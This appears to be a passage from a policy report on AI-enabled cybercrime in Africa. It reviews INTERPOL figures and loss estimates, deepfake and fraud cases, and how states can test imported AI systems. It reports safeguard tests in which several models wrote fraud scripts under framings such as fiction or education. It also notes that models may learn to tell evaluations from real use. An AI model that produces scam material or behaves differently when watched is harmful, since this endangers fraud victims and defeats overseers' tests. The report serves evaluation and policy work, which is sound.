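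Central Africa has fewer recorded attacks and weaker defences. INTERPOL suspects that victims there rarely report ransomware, and it found no coordinated emergency response between countries. Only Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa require organisations to disclose a breach within three days, so governments elsewhere may never learn of a breach.

A country can become less vulnerable even as its exposure grows. According to INTERPOL, Nigeria cut fraud in 2024 by linking phone numbers to national identity records. In 2025 the fraud hotspots moved to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where identity checks were easier to evade.

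### What INTERPOL's survey measured

INTERPOL (2026) announced in a press release on 3 August 2026 that AI was enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes in Africa. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) repeated the figure as a share of reported incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* as a share of all reported digital crime.

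The figure is almost certainly a share of countries, not of crimes. It comes from a survey that 36 African countries answered in 2025, and INTERPOL breaks it down into 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently". Those words make sense as a description of how often a police force sees AI in its cases, but not of a single crime. The chart beside the text supports this reading, because it shows five possible answers: frequently, occasionally, rarely, never and not sure.

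The arithmetic is also consistent with this reading. Seventeen of 36 countries is 47 per cent, and three of 36 is 8 per cent. The combined 20 countries are 55.6 per cent, which rounds to 56, so INTERPOL seems to have reached 55 by adding the two rounded figures. Some doubt remains, and only the questionnaire could resolve it.

INTERPOL's figure of 55 per cent is the share of countries, 20 of 36, that saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. Three of them saw it frequently. The share of crimes that involved AI could be far lower than 55 per cent, or higher, because few forensic units know much about AI and a well-written phishing email does not show whether AI wrote it. INTERPOL calls the result a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure.

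The survey's other well-known figure, that 72 per cent of countries have scam centres, is based on a count of countries (26 of 36). Of the 26, nine described the centres as very or extremely present, twelve as moderately present and five as only slightly present. Of the other ten, six reported none and four had no information.

The term "scam centre" also covers very different places. INTERPOL describes facilities that hold people against their will and force them to defraud others. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a global study that includes Africa, also counts operations in prisons, flats and small offices. A country whose police had raided one flat could fairly answer "slightly present", so the 72 per cent does not mean that most African countries have large compounds run on forced labour.

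### How much money do people lose?

Estimates of Africa's losses differ by a factor of more than 100 because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $193 million (2024) | Cases in Operation Serengeti | Police investigations |
| $485 million (2025) | Cases in Operation Serengeti 2.0 | Police investigations |
| At least $5 billion (2025) | Direct damage from cybercrime across Africa | Combined estimates that INTERPOL cites |
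| $57.8 billion (one year) | Scams and cyber fraud across Africa | Attributed to a survey organisation |

INTERPOL reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. These figures are the results of two police operations, not totals for the continent.

INTERPOL cites Microsoft for the losses. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) credits the World Economic Forum. The Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* lists the exact amounts, $192,976,558 and $484,965,199, as losses linked to the two Serengeti operations and cites INTERPOL as the source. INTERPOL therefore republished its own operational results as a measure of all reported losses.

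Each operation lasted only two or three months. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) described the first amount as losses "worldwide", so some of the victims were probably outside Africa. CyberScoop described the second amount as losses from crimes allegedly committed by people involved in the schemes police targeted.

A single investment fraud in Zambia explains the increase. According to INTERPOL's *Spotlight Cybercrime Impact*, 65,000 people lost around $300 million in it. Without that case, the 2025 operation would have recorded about $185 million in losses and 23,000 victims, both lower than in 2024. INTERPOL says that AI-facilitated scams, stolen passwords and automated manipulation were the main causes of the increase, but it does not mention AI when it describes the Zambian fraud.

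The highest estimate appears in *Africa Lost $57.8 Billion To Cybercrime* (2026), an article promoting a finance conference. It credits the figure to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), an international anti-fraud organisation, but does not explain how GASA calculated it.

GASA surveys the public, so it can pick up losses that victims never report to the police. Its *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026) found that 36 per cent of adults had lost money or data and only 7 per cent had reported the incident to the authorities. The share who reported was 4 per cent in *State of Scams in Nigeria* (2026) and 6 per cent in *State of Scams in South Africa* (2026). Roughly a fifth to a third of victims went to the authorities if these are shares of everyone surveyed, but only 4 to 7 per cent did if they are shares of victims.

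Underreporting does not account for the gap, even on the lower reading that only 4 per cent of losses reached the police. If the 2025 operation had included all reported losses, the true total would be about $12 billion, a fifth of the estimate credited to GASA. The operation covered only selected cases, so the total could be higher by an unknown amount.

A few large losses can also distort survey estimates. The 2025 survey for GASA and Feedzai's *Global State of Scams* covered 1,000 adults each in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. If GASA multiplied the average loss by Africa's roughly 800 million adults, one respondent who reported losing $10,000 would add $2 billion to the total.

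The four countries also differ too much to represent the other 51. GASA's *State of Scams in Africa* (2026), the newer survey, found that 68 per cent of adults across the four had encountered a scam and 21 per cent had lost money. The share who had encountered one was 92 per cent in Kenya, 84 per cent in Nigeria and 85 per cent in South Africa, so Egypt's must have been far lower.

The results also change sharply from year to year. GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) found that 23 per cent of adults worldwide had lost money to scams, while its *Global State of Scams* (2026) put the figure at 9 per cent. The share who had encountered a scam rose from 57 to 75 per cent. The fall in the share who lost money is more likely to reflect a change in the questions or method than such a sudden improvement.

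Losses of $57.8 billion would be about 2 per cent of Africa's economic output. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite estimates that scams cost the world more than $1 trillion in 2024, almost 1 per cent of global output. Africa could lose twice that share, but its people have less money in accounts that criminals can reach. BusinessTech's *R2 billion stolen from South Africans* (2026) gives a much lower figure from bank data, about 2 billion rand (roughly $110 million) in digital banking fraud in South Africa in 2025, although this leaves out most other scams. Africa's losses from scams probably amount to several billion dollars a year, and no published figure shows how much of that involves AI.

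### Six harms and the evidence for them

The table lists the main harms and whether the evidence shows that AI played a part in each case.

| Harm | Case | Is AI's role documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment fraud | Uganda, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, but the losses are uncertain |
| Synthetic identities and mobile money fraud | Kenya, 2025 | No |
| Sextortion | Côte d'Ivoire, arrests over a 2022 case | No |
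| Election manipulation | Ghana, 2024 | Yes, but not its effect on voters |
| State surveillance | Uganda, 2020 | Yes, by the police themselves |
| Attacks on public systems | Namibia, 2024 | No |

In **deepfake investment fraud**, criminals use public recordings of a trusted person to make a video in which that person appears to recommend a fake trading platform, then spread it on social media. Victims send the money themselves, which defeats much of a bank's security, because that security is designed to stop thieves using someone else's card or password. TechCabal's *Visa threats report* (2026), supplied by the payments company Visa, describes criminals increasingly using AI to get people to authorise payments.

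Watchdog Uganda (2025) reported on 2 April 2025 that a fake video showed the Ugandan billionaire Sudhir Ruparelia promoting a financial platform. He denied any link to it and urged Ugandans to be careful, according to Trumpet News' *Ugandan billionaire Sudhir Ruparelia targeted in AI-Generated fraud Scheme* (2025). INTERPOL puts the losses at more than $2 million, but its source is a news article about his warning, so the total is less certain than the fraud itself. The exposure evidently did not deter criminals from using his image, as Eagle Online's *It Is a Scam* (2026) reported another fake a year later, made to look like a news report and promoting a platform called OredexiaMarket.

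**Synthetic identities** combine real personal data, often stolen, with invented details. Criminals can use AI to produce a matching face or document, then open a bank account, take out a mobile loan or register a SIM card in the name of someone who does not exist. Mobile money makes this profitable because a phone number can also serve as a bank account.

INTERPOL relies on Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, for much of its evidence on synthetic identities, and names no individual African case. The closest documented example is SIM swapping in Kenya, where INTERPOL reports more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and an estimated $3.8 million taken from mobile wallets in 2025, or about $31 per card. But SIM swapping targets real customers, often by deceiving a phone company's staff, and does not need AI. INTERPOL also reports a 327 per cent rise in this fraud, but the headline of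 the article it cites refers to a rise in *investigations*.

**Sextortion** is blackmail with intimate images. Some offenders obtain real images by pretending to be a romantic partner, and others use fakes. AI can make a convincing fake from an ordinary social media photograph, so offenders can blackmail people who never shared an intimate image.

The security company TrendAI recorded 600,000 sextortion detections in Africa in 2025, but these do not count victims. Most came from networks of infected computers that send the same threat to huge numbers of people, a method that does not depend on AI. In the best-documented African case, police in Côte d'Ivoire arrested four suspects over the sextortion of an American teenager in 2022. INTERPOL does not attribute that crime to AI. It blames deepfakes for most of a fivefold rise in losses among young victims in Ghana in 2025, but its source is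 a newspaper opinion article. Shame keeps many victims from going to the police, so official records probably miss most cases.

**Election manipulation** with AI can make a few people look like a large group. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts connected with Ghana's December 2024 presidential election. A self-described youth organisation had used them to write comments on its own social media posts. This is fairly strong evidence of an attempt to influence voters, because OpenAI could see what its users generated, but it does not show whether anyone changed their vote.

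Segun and colleagues also report that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories before Kenya's 2022 election. The BBC article they cite covers misinformation about candidates' academic qualifications, so it is weaker support for the claim about AI.

**State surveillance** exposes people to harm from their own government. Cameras photograph faces in public, software compares them with stored images, and police receive possible matches. Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 news report on Uganda's use of Chinese-made cameras after anti-government protests, in which police said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. The figure does not indicate how many matches were wrong or how many suspects were protesters. Activists in Zimbabwe have raised fears of similar surveillance by cameras in Bulawayo. Data protection laws may offer little help because they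 usually have exceptions for public security.

**Attacks on poorly maintained public systems** mostly exploit known weaknesses. In December 2024 attackers took about 500,000 personal and financial records from Namibia's national telecoms company. INTERPOL attributes the breach to an administrators' page that anyone on the internet could reach in one part of its report, and to outdated software in another. The attackers did not need AI to exploit either weakness. In August 2025 ransomware halted cargo clearance at Nigeria's main ports and cost importers an estimated $18 million in storage fees.

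AI-enabled cyberattacks are among the better-documented harms, because a closed port or a leaked database is hard to hide. But most of the evidence is about cybercrime in general.

### What stronger models and autonomous agents change

Stronger AI models make it harder to check who someone is, even on a video call, which was a reasonable test until recently. OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates Dubai Prince, Defrauds Victims* (2026) describes fraudsters, some linked to Nigerian criminal groups, who used deepfakes to pose as Dubai's crown prince on live calls. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so the Nigerian link needs confirming, but the case suggests that AI fraud can affect African states as places where offenders work as well as where victims live.

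Business email compromise is both run from African countries and aimed at companies in them. Criminals impersonate a manager or supplier and ask an employee to send a payment to a new account. TrendAI traced 70 per cent of its African detections to South Africa and 29 per cent to Nigeria, while many of the targets were American or European companies. In Senegal, the target was a petroleum company, and police froze the receiving account before the criminals could take $7.9 million. INTERPOL reports that criminals now use AI to copy an executive's tone and a company's jargon.

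Microsoft reports that attackers also use AI to write in local languages and fit local customs, and that they test many advanced methods in Africa first. It estimates that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That figure is an upper limit from a company that sells security products, but even a much smaller gain would make it worthwhile to defraud people who have little money.

Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, could extend this to hacking. INTERPOL presents a diagram by TrendAI of how a gang could organise such a system, with a planning program directing separate agents that research victims, send phishing messages and commit fraud. The diagram does not describe an African case.

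INTERPOL's evidence on AI ransomware is also weaker than its summary suggests. The summary describes the Qilin and Akira groups' ransomware as AI-driven. Later in the report, INTERPOL acknowledges that PromptLock, a program that uses a language model to write its own malicious code, is an academic concept that criminals have not used. The report names no attack in Africa that an autonomous agent carried out from start to finish.

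The risk is still growing, because agents can complete much longer software tasks than they could a year ago, as METR's measurements show. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for insecure systems, found more than 6,000 exploitable weaknesses in Africa in 2025, many in outdated routers and other equipment with well-known flaws. A small town council or clinic may have escaped attack only because no skilled criminal thought it worth the time. Agents would reduce the time an attack takes, so the least protected institutions could face the largest increase in attacks, even if they have put little online.

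Better AI can also help defenders spot unusual payments and fake documents. 256 Business News' *Africa faces surge in AI fraud as deepfakes redefine identity threats* reports that Sumsub found overall fraud down by 54 per cent in Nigeria, 42 per cent in Kenya and 31 per cent in South Africa, even as deepfakes and synthetic identities increased. Sumsub has a commercial reason to emphasise new threats but little reason to understate overall fraud, so the decline is the more credible of its two findings.

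## How can a state judge AI systems it cannot test itself?

Banks, clinics and ministries in Africa increasingly buy AI tools from foreign companies, including tools to detect AI-assisted fraud. To find out whether these tools are safe for its citizens, a government can test them or rely on someone else's tests. The tests that matter most to patients and bank customers require people who know the local language and setting but very little computing power, so more African states could run them than now do. Testing advanced models for their most dangerous abilities is much harder, and few states anywhere can do it alone.

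### What an evaluation takes

Take a health ministry that is thinking of offering patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines in Hausa. To evaluate it, the ministry needs five things:

- a question narrow enough to have an answer, such as how often the chatbot gives advice that could hurt someone
- access to the chatbot in the version and with the settings that patients will use
- test items, in this case questions written the way Hausa speakers write them
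- graders who speak Hausa and know enough about medicines to notice a wrong dose
- an official who can act on the result, by refusing to buy the chatbot or making the supplier fix it.

How an AI model behaves in a test can depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that most businesses add when they build on a general-purpose model and that users never see. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) tested whether six commercial models would produce fraud material such as scam text messages. Mistral Small did so in 99.4 per cent of cases with no system prompt, and in 3.1 per cent after the researchers added a general instruction to refuse harmful requests. A ministry that tested the model in one of these set-ups would learn very little about how it behaves in the other.

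### Testing models and testing products

Evaluations differ greatly in what they require. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what harm a model could do on its own or help a criminal do, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a network. Tests of safeguards check whether the model refuses such requests and how easily a user can get round the refusal. Product tests check whether a finished tool works for the people who will use it.

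| Kind of test | Typical question | What it needs | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Could the model break into a power company's systems? | Specialists, secure computers, close access from the developer | Large |
| Safeguards | Will the model write a scam message in Swahili? | An ordinary paid account, skilled attackers, fluent speakers | Moderate |
| Product in local use | Does a bank's chatbot recognise a genuine alert from a Nigerian bank? | The finished product, local examples, graders who know the sector | Small |

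Segun and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of the most advanced models. In *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026) count about 256 data centres in Africa, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom, and find that access to specialised AI chips is very limited outside a few countries. This shortage mainly affects tests of dangerous capabilities. In most tests of safeguards and products, the model runs on the supplier's computers and the tester needs only an internet connection.

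Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that the world's AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks and neglect deployment risks, which arise when a system is used among particular institutions and people. A model can pass every advanced safety test and still do harm as part of a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, or a welfare system with no right of appeal. Orembo, who works at the policy organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, accepts that the risks from advanced models are real. These risks are arguably greater for Africa than Orembo's argument suggests, because a model that can break into well-defended networks would break into many African ones more easily.

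### What 300 test questions can show

If the ministry puts 300 Hausa questions to the chatbot and the graders find no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be above zero. A chatbot that fails on a share *p* of all questions has a (1 − *p*)^300 chance of answering 300 independent questions without a failure. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent, so the ministry can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of questions gives roughly the same limit. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

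The table shows the work required if the ministry repeated the test in 25 languages and found no failures, assuming a grader needs five minutes per answer.

| Questions per language | True failure rate is below | Answers to grade | Hours of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,500 | 208 |
| 300 | 1% | 7,500 | 625 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75,000 | 6,250 |

The 625 hours are about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person, or 25 hours for each language. At $20 an hour, the grading would cost $12,500. Writing or translating the questions could take as long again, and having a second person grade every answer would double the grading time. Finding trained graders in 25 languages is probably harder than finding the money. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so this test would leave out most of them.

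A limit of 1 per cent is also not very reassuring. A chatbot that answered 100,000 questions a day and failed on 0.5 per cent of them would give 500 dangerous answers daily, yet it would have a 22 per cent chance of passing a 300-question test. If it failed on one question in 1,000, the test would show no failures about 74 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent in each of 25 languages, we would expect about one language to pass by luck.

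The calculation holds only if the test questions resemble the ones patients ask and graders catch every failure. If graders missed half of the dangerous answers, the limit would double to 2 per cent. Patients mix languages, send voice messages and hold long conversations, and a few users will try to make the chatbot misbehave. The result covers only the version the ministry tested, and suppliers update their models often. A chatbot that refused to answer anything would pass, so the ministry would also have to count useful answers.

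Some models may also behave differently during a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises a scientific report backed by more than 30 countries, and lists models that learn to tell evaluations from real use among the report's critical findings. A test would be harder for models to recognise if it used real patients' questions, with names removed, instead of questions that officials invent.

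### Safety results in African languages

Published safety results for African languages are scarce. In one of the few relevant exercises, Singapore led Kenya and other members of the international network of AI safety institutes in testing two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili, in 2025. The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages, as did the reliability of the AI systems used as graders alongside people. Automated grading could remove most of the 625 hours in the example above, but a ministry would first have to check it against human graders in each language.

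Most other evidence measures how capable a model is, which affects safety when people rely on its answers. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) finds that AI works best in English, and that the gap with other languages is wider than global benchmarks (standard test sets) suggest. On an Arabic benchmark, a model developed in the region outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap grows for dialects, and several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Models could also lose accuracy in Moroccan or Sudanese Arabic, so a good score in standard Arabic may overstate how well they serve people in Casablanca or Khartoum.

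Orembo cites preliminary findings from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which describe AI systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides." Such errors rarely appear in tests of advanced models because the tests seldom include the languages concerned.

Existing English tests work poorly when translated, although translating them is the quickest way to fill this gap. Uduimoh and colleagues cite research in which benchmarks translated into African languages kept questions about Western life that meant little locally. They also find that none of four widely used safety benchmarks includes Nigerian institutions. Segun and colleagues propose new benchmarks for more than 25 African languages, mainly for an early warning system that would detect fake content and organised disinformation. A ministry testing a medical chatbot would therefore need different questions.

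### What African states can test today

Segun and colleagues found that 11 of 41 African states (26.8 per cent) had any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers collected evidence between November 2021 and November 2023. They counted government plans and actions as well as work by universities or campaign groups, so a state could qualify without having tested anything. Kenya's evidence included a section in its digital masterplan on the need for a future AI strategy.

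Africa had the lowest average safety score of any region in the same index. Yet its share of countries that had taken steps on safety looks typical, since ICTworks reports a worldwide figure of 38 countries, or 28 per cent. The worldwide count may well use a stricter definition than the African one.

Citing the index's second edition, published in July 2026, Le360 reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria had recently adopted new measures on AI safety. Africa still had the lowest overall score, 21.79 out of 100 compared with a global average of 35. The index attributes the gap more to differences in administrative, technical and financial capacity than to a lack of ambition, and many governments have too few specialists who can assess an AI system.

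No African state had a dedicated AI safety institute when Segun and colleagues published their paper in August 2025, and none appears to have opened one since. Three newer bodies come closest:

- **Rwanda** approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026, its first institution devoted entirely to AI, as reported by Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*.
- **South Africa** hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town runs with a research organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes research, training and policy work, including registers of the harms that AI does to women and girls. Canadian and British public money pays for the hub.
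- **Eswatini's** standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. Its testing laboratory is still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), and it cannot certify products until it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The centre will begin with the standards authority's own operations.

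Kenya has the strongest international position. It sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, to the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* lists the network's main subjects as AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models and risk assessment for advanced systems. Segun and colleagues describe Kenya as the only African member. The other members they list, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, all have their own institutes.

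Kenya was still taking part in July 2026, when Orembo wrote that the country needed the technical capacity to evaluate imported models and contribute its own benchmarks. Its Communications Authority also runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try new AI applications under supervision. Foreign grants and multinational companies pay for most of Kenya's AI research, according to the International Science Council (2026), so much of the relevant expertise depends on outside money.

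### Four ways to fill the gap

The four main options suit different kinds of test, so a state could sensibly use more than one. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Suits best | Main cost | Whom the state depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on other regulators | Dangerous capabilities | A few officials who can read technical reports | Foreign regulators and what they publish |
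| Joining tests run abroad | Safeguards in widely spoken languages | Translators, graders and travel | The organisers and the AI companies |
| A shared African institute | Safeguards, and later some dangerous capabilities | Several million dollars a year | Donors and other African governments |
| Local tests by sector | Products in local use | Local test items and graders | The companies, if they test themselves |

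#### Relying on other regulators

Medicines agencies offer a model called regulatory reliance. When a company applies to sell a drug that a larger agency has already approved, a small agency can study the larger one's assessment instead of repeating the whole review. It checks that the product is the same and that local conditions do not change the balance of risks, then makes its own decision. The World Health Organization encourages this practice, which lets an agency with few scientists use their time on products that nobody else has assessed.

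The main objection is that an AI system changes more between countries than a tablet does. By the time a bank in Lagos uses a model, it may be a newer version, with a different system prompt and working in another language. In the Nigerian tests, changing only the system prompt moved Mistral Small from supplying almost every fraud script requested to refusing almost every one.

Foreign regulators may not have assessed the product either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, before selling them. But Uduimoh and colleagues note that the Act leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so a Nigerian regulator that relied on European assessments would find none for these tools, which its banks buy most often.

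Relying on foreign test results works better for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can find flaws in banking software in London can also find them in Lusaka. A state would need only a few people to read the published results and ask the developer whether they apply to the version on sale. But it would depend on foreign institutes to test for the right risks and publish what they find. As Orembo points out, those institutes depend on voluntary agreements with AI companies for access to the models. If a company ended its agreement, every state that relied on the results could be left without them.

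#### Joining tests run abroad

A state that joins a test organised by others contributes languages and local knowledge that the organisers lack, and its staff learn by doing the work. Grading a 300-question test in one language would take about 25 hours. Translation, travel and meetings would add to the cost, but the total should be small even for a poor ministry. Kenya's part in the Swahili exercise shows that a state can do this without an institute.

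In return, the state accepts the organisers' choice of models, harms and timetable. Kenya may also learn little from testing general-purpose models about the products its hospitals and lenders use. The main objection is that very few states can take part. Orembo argues that governments outside the network lose a say in what counts as a safety problem and a chance to test foreign systems. Every African state except Kenya is outside the network.

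Universities and campaign groups can also assess AI systems. Fifteen organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at a summit in India in February 2026. They plan joint research and assessments led by local communities. One member, Masakhane, works on African languages and has skills that such assessments would need. The members can publish evidence of a failure, but they cannot make a supplier fix it.

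#### A shared African institute

Segun and colleagues want a single AI safety institute for the continent. It would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Orembo makes a similar case for an institute that works through the African Union, since most of the Union's members could not afford their own.

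Neither proposal comes with a budget. A staff of 30 at an average cost of $60,000 each, for example, would cost $1.8 million a year. If computing, travel and offices cost as much again, the total would be $3.6 million a year, or about $65,000 for each AU member. That would pay for tests of safeguards in major African languages, but not for an institute on the scale of the British one, whose predecessor started with £100 million in 2023.

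The institute would probably depend on donors. Canada and Britain already fund the Cape Town hub through a programme that also pays for the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance publishes that index, helps to run the hub and employs the institute proposal's lead authors. The center therefore produces much of the evidence for a gap that it is well placed to fill, although other sources easily confirm the lack of African institutes.

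The AU could set up an AI institute without a treaty, as it did with the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. The Assembly adopted that agency's statute in January 2016, and it opened a year later without waiting for ratifications. An institute created by treaty could wait as long as the African Medicines Agency, whose treaty took 33 months to enter into force. The strongest objection is that the AU may take years to set up an institute, which would then have no power over any product. The AU has apparently still not designated the safety centre it promised in its 2024 AI strategy. Once set up, the institute could advise national regulators, who would still need the legal power to act on its findings.

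#### Local tests by sector

Uduimoh and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that Nigeria's financial regulators require tests before banks and payment companies adopt an AI system. The central bank's yearly checks cover only systems already in use, and no rule specifies what a company must test before buying an AI system. The researchers built a test kit called SafeAlert to show that such tests are feasible.

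SafeAlert has two parts. The first contains 160 requests for fraud material across eight types of fraud, including SIM swaps and fake job offers. Some are direct, and others are presented as being for education, fiction or an internal test. The second contains 150 messages for a model to label as safe, suspicious or a scam. The researchers modelled the 66 safe messages on alerts that real Nigerian banks and payment companies send, and a Nigerian security specialist reviewed every label. Two rounds of review led to 24 corrections.

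The table counts how many of the 160 requests each model answered with usable fraud material.

| Model | No system prompt | General safety prompt | Nigerian fintech prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 88 | 7 | 1 |
| Mistral Small | 159 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 125 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 136 | 138 | 93 |

A simple instruction fixed most of the problem for some models but did not help Qwen. Grok had no failures in 160 requests, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.9 per cent.

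The message test revealed a different weakness, as some models flagged many genuine bank messages as scams. Without a system prompt, Mistral Small did this to 84.8 per cent of genuine messages and GPT-4o mini to 81.8 per cent. The general safety prompt cut these false alarms to 45.5 and 39.4 per cent, but the detailed Nigerian prompt did less well, leaving both models at 48.5 per cent. Llama had the fewest false alarms with the Nigerian prompt, at 6.1 per cent, but missed about a quarter of the scams. Grok did best overall, with 9.1 per cent false alarms and 3.4 per cent of scams missed. A bank that checked only whether a model refuses harmful requests would not have found these errors.

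False alarms also cost money. Uduimoh and colleagues cite a British government algorithm that flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims as high risk over three years. Two-thirds were legitimate, and the unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million.

The researchers paid less than $2.50 in fees to run all six models, and they conclude that regulators lack a rule, not money. But the labor cost more than the fees. One person scored 2,880 answers to the fraud requests, which would take 48 hours at one minute each or 240 hours at five. Writing and checking the test items took still more time. The total cost is modest for a bank but a burden for a regulator that wants to repeat the test on every new model.

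The proposal has three levels. Lower-risk customer tools would be tested only on whether they can tell genuine local messages from scams. The middle level adds tests that request fraud material under different system prompts. The highest level, for fraud detection systems, also requires someone independent of the developer and the buyer to verify the results. Uduimoh and colleagues argue that the central bank could add these duties to its existing rules against money laundering without a new act of parliament.

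The main objection is that, below the highest level, companies would mostly test their own systems, and the regulator would need staff who can recognize a poor test. SafeAlert's message set is also public, which helps small companies but lets a supplier tune its model to pass. A regulator could keep some messages secret and change them every year.

SafeAlert is a demonstration rather than a finished standard. The researchers wrote the messages instead of collecting real ones, used only English although Nigerian scammers also write in Pidgin, and had one person score the fraud requests. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Much of the AI that banks use against fraud probably analyses transactions rather than messages, and would need a different test.

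Health is an obvious next sector. The African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi has joined a 7.7 billion shilling (roughly $60 million) global initiative on AI in health, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa*. It will identify the most important tools in use and strengthen local capacity to evaluate them. Governments could apply the same approach to the systems they use. In the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, AI in public services was the weakest area measured, and governments often failed to disclose or monitor such systems, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. A ministry can require test results in its contract for a system before parliament passes any AI law.

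## What can governments do about AI misuse without testing models?

A government can make AI misuse less profitable without knowing how the model behind it works. A fraudster using a cloned voice or fake video makes money only when somebody pays, and the payment usually passes through a bank, a mobile money company or a phone number that the state already regulates. Controls on payments, phones and evidence work the same way whether or not AI produced the message, which helps because few African police forces can tell whether it did.

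The table lists the main measures, starting with those that need the least capacity.

| Measure | Who does most of the work | What the state must supply | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in public contracts | Suppliers | A standard clause and someone to check it | Almost none |
| New offences | Parliament, then police | A short bill | Almost none on deterrence |
| Incident reporting | Banks, phone companies, public bodies | A deadline, one form and staff who read it | Mostly evidence of what goes wrong without it |
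| Fraud controls | Banks, mobile money and phone companies | Rules and, for some controls, an identity register | Nigeria's losses halved in 2025, for several possible reasons |
| Quick account freezes | Banks and police | A legal power and a desk that answers at night | Individual successes |
| Evidence from platforms | Police and prosecutors | Trained officers and a legal route abroad | Patchy |

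### Conditions in public contracts

A ministry can set conditions when it buys a system, usually without a new law. The useful conditions are ordinary security rules. The supplier must keep administrator pages off the open internet, install updates, test its backups and report any breach within a day. If the system checks faces or identity documents, the supplier must also show how often AI-made fakes get past it.

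Backups have the clearest value. Uganda's electricity transmission company used them to restore service after a suspected ransomware attack in August 2025, and INTERPOL wants governments to require backup and recovery standards in all public institutions.

These conditions fail when nobody checks them, and they are hard to impose when a foreign lender chooses the supplier. Nigeria already requires federal bodies to get one agency's approval for larger AI purchases, and that agency could check the conditions for every ministry.

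### Offences for deepfake fraud and intimate images

Using a deepfake to take someone's money is already fraud in most legal systems, so a special offence adds little. Even so, eleven of the 36 countries in INTERPOL's 2025 survey called for urgent legal reform in areas that included AI-facilitated fraud. Reform may matter where police can preserve data or request help from abroad only for a fixed list of cybercrimes.

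Laws on intimate images can have a more serious gap. A law about photographs taken of a victim may not cover a fake made from an ordinary profile picture. South Africa's Cybercrimes Act avoids this by covering images that are "real or simulated". The offence should also cover threats to publish, since blackmailers use them to get paid. Similar definitions in neighbouring states also help, because countries often refuse to extradite someone for an act that is not a crime under their own law.

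Such laws are easier to pass than to apply, as INTERPOL finds that most agencies have no specialists in digital sexual abuse and no procedures for supporting victims. The laws also need narrow wording, because a general ban on false content would give officials the kind of power that several governments have already used against journalists.

### Incident reporting

A reporting rule requires an organisation to tell the authorities about an attack or fraud by a deadline, so that the authorities can warn others and trace the money. Five African countries have a deadline of three days or less, and Ghana's is the shortest, at 24 hours. In 2025, Burkina Faso opened an online platform where citizens can report cybercrime themselves.

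In INTERPOL's survey, 32 of 36 countries called underreporting a widespread problem. They blamed the lack of a formal way to report, fear for reputations, weak forensic skills and uncertainty about what the law requires.

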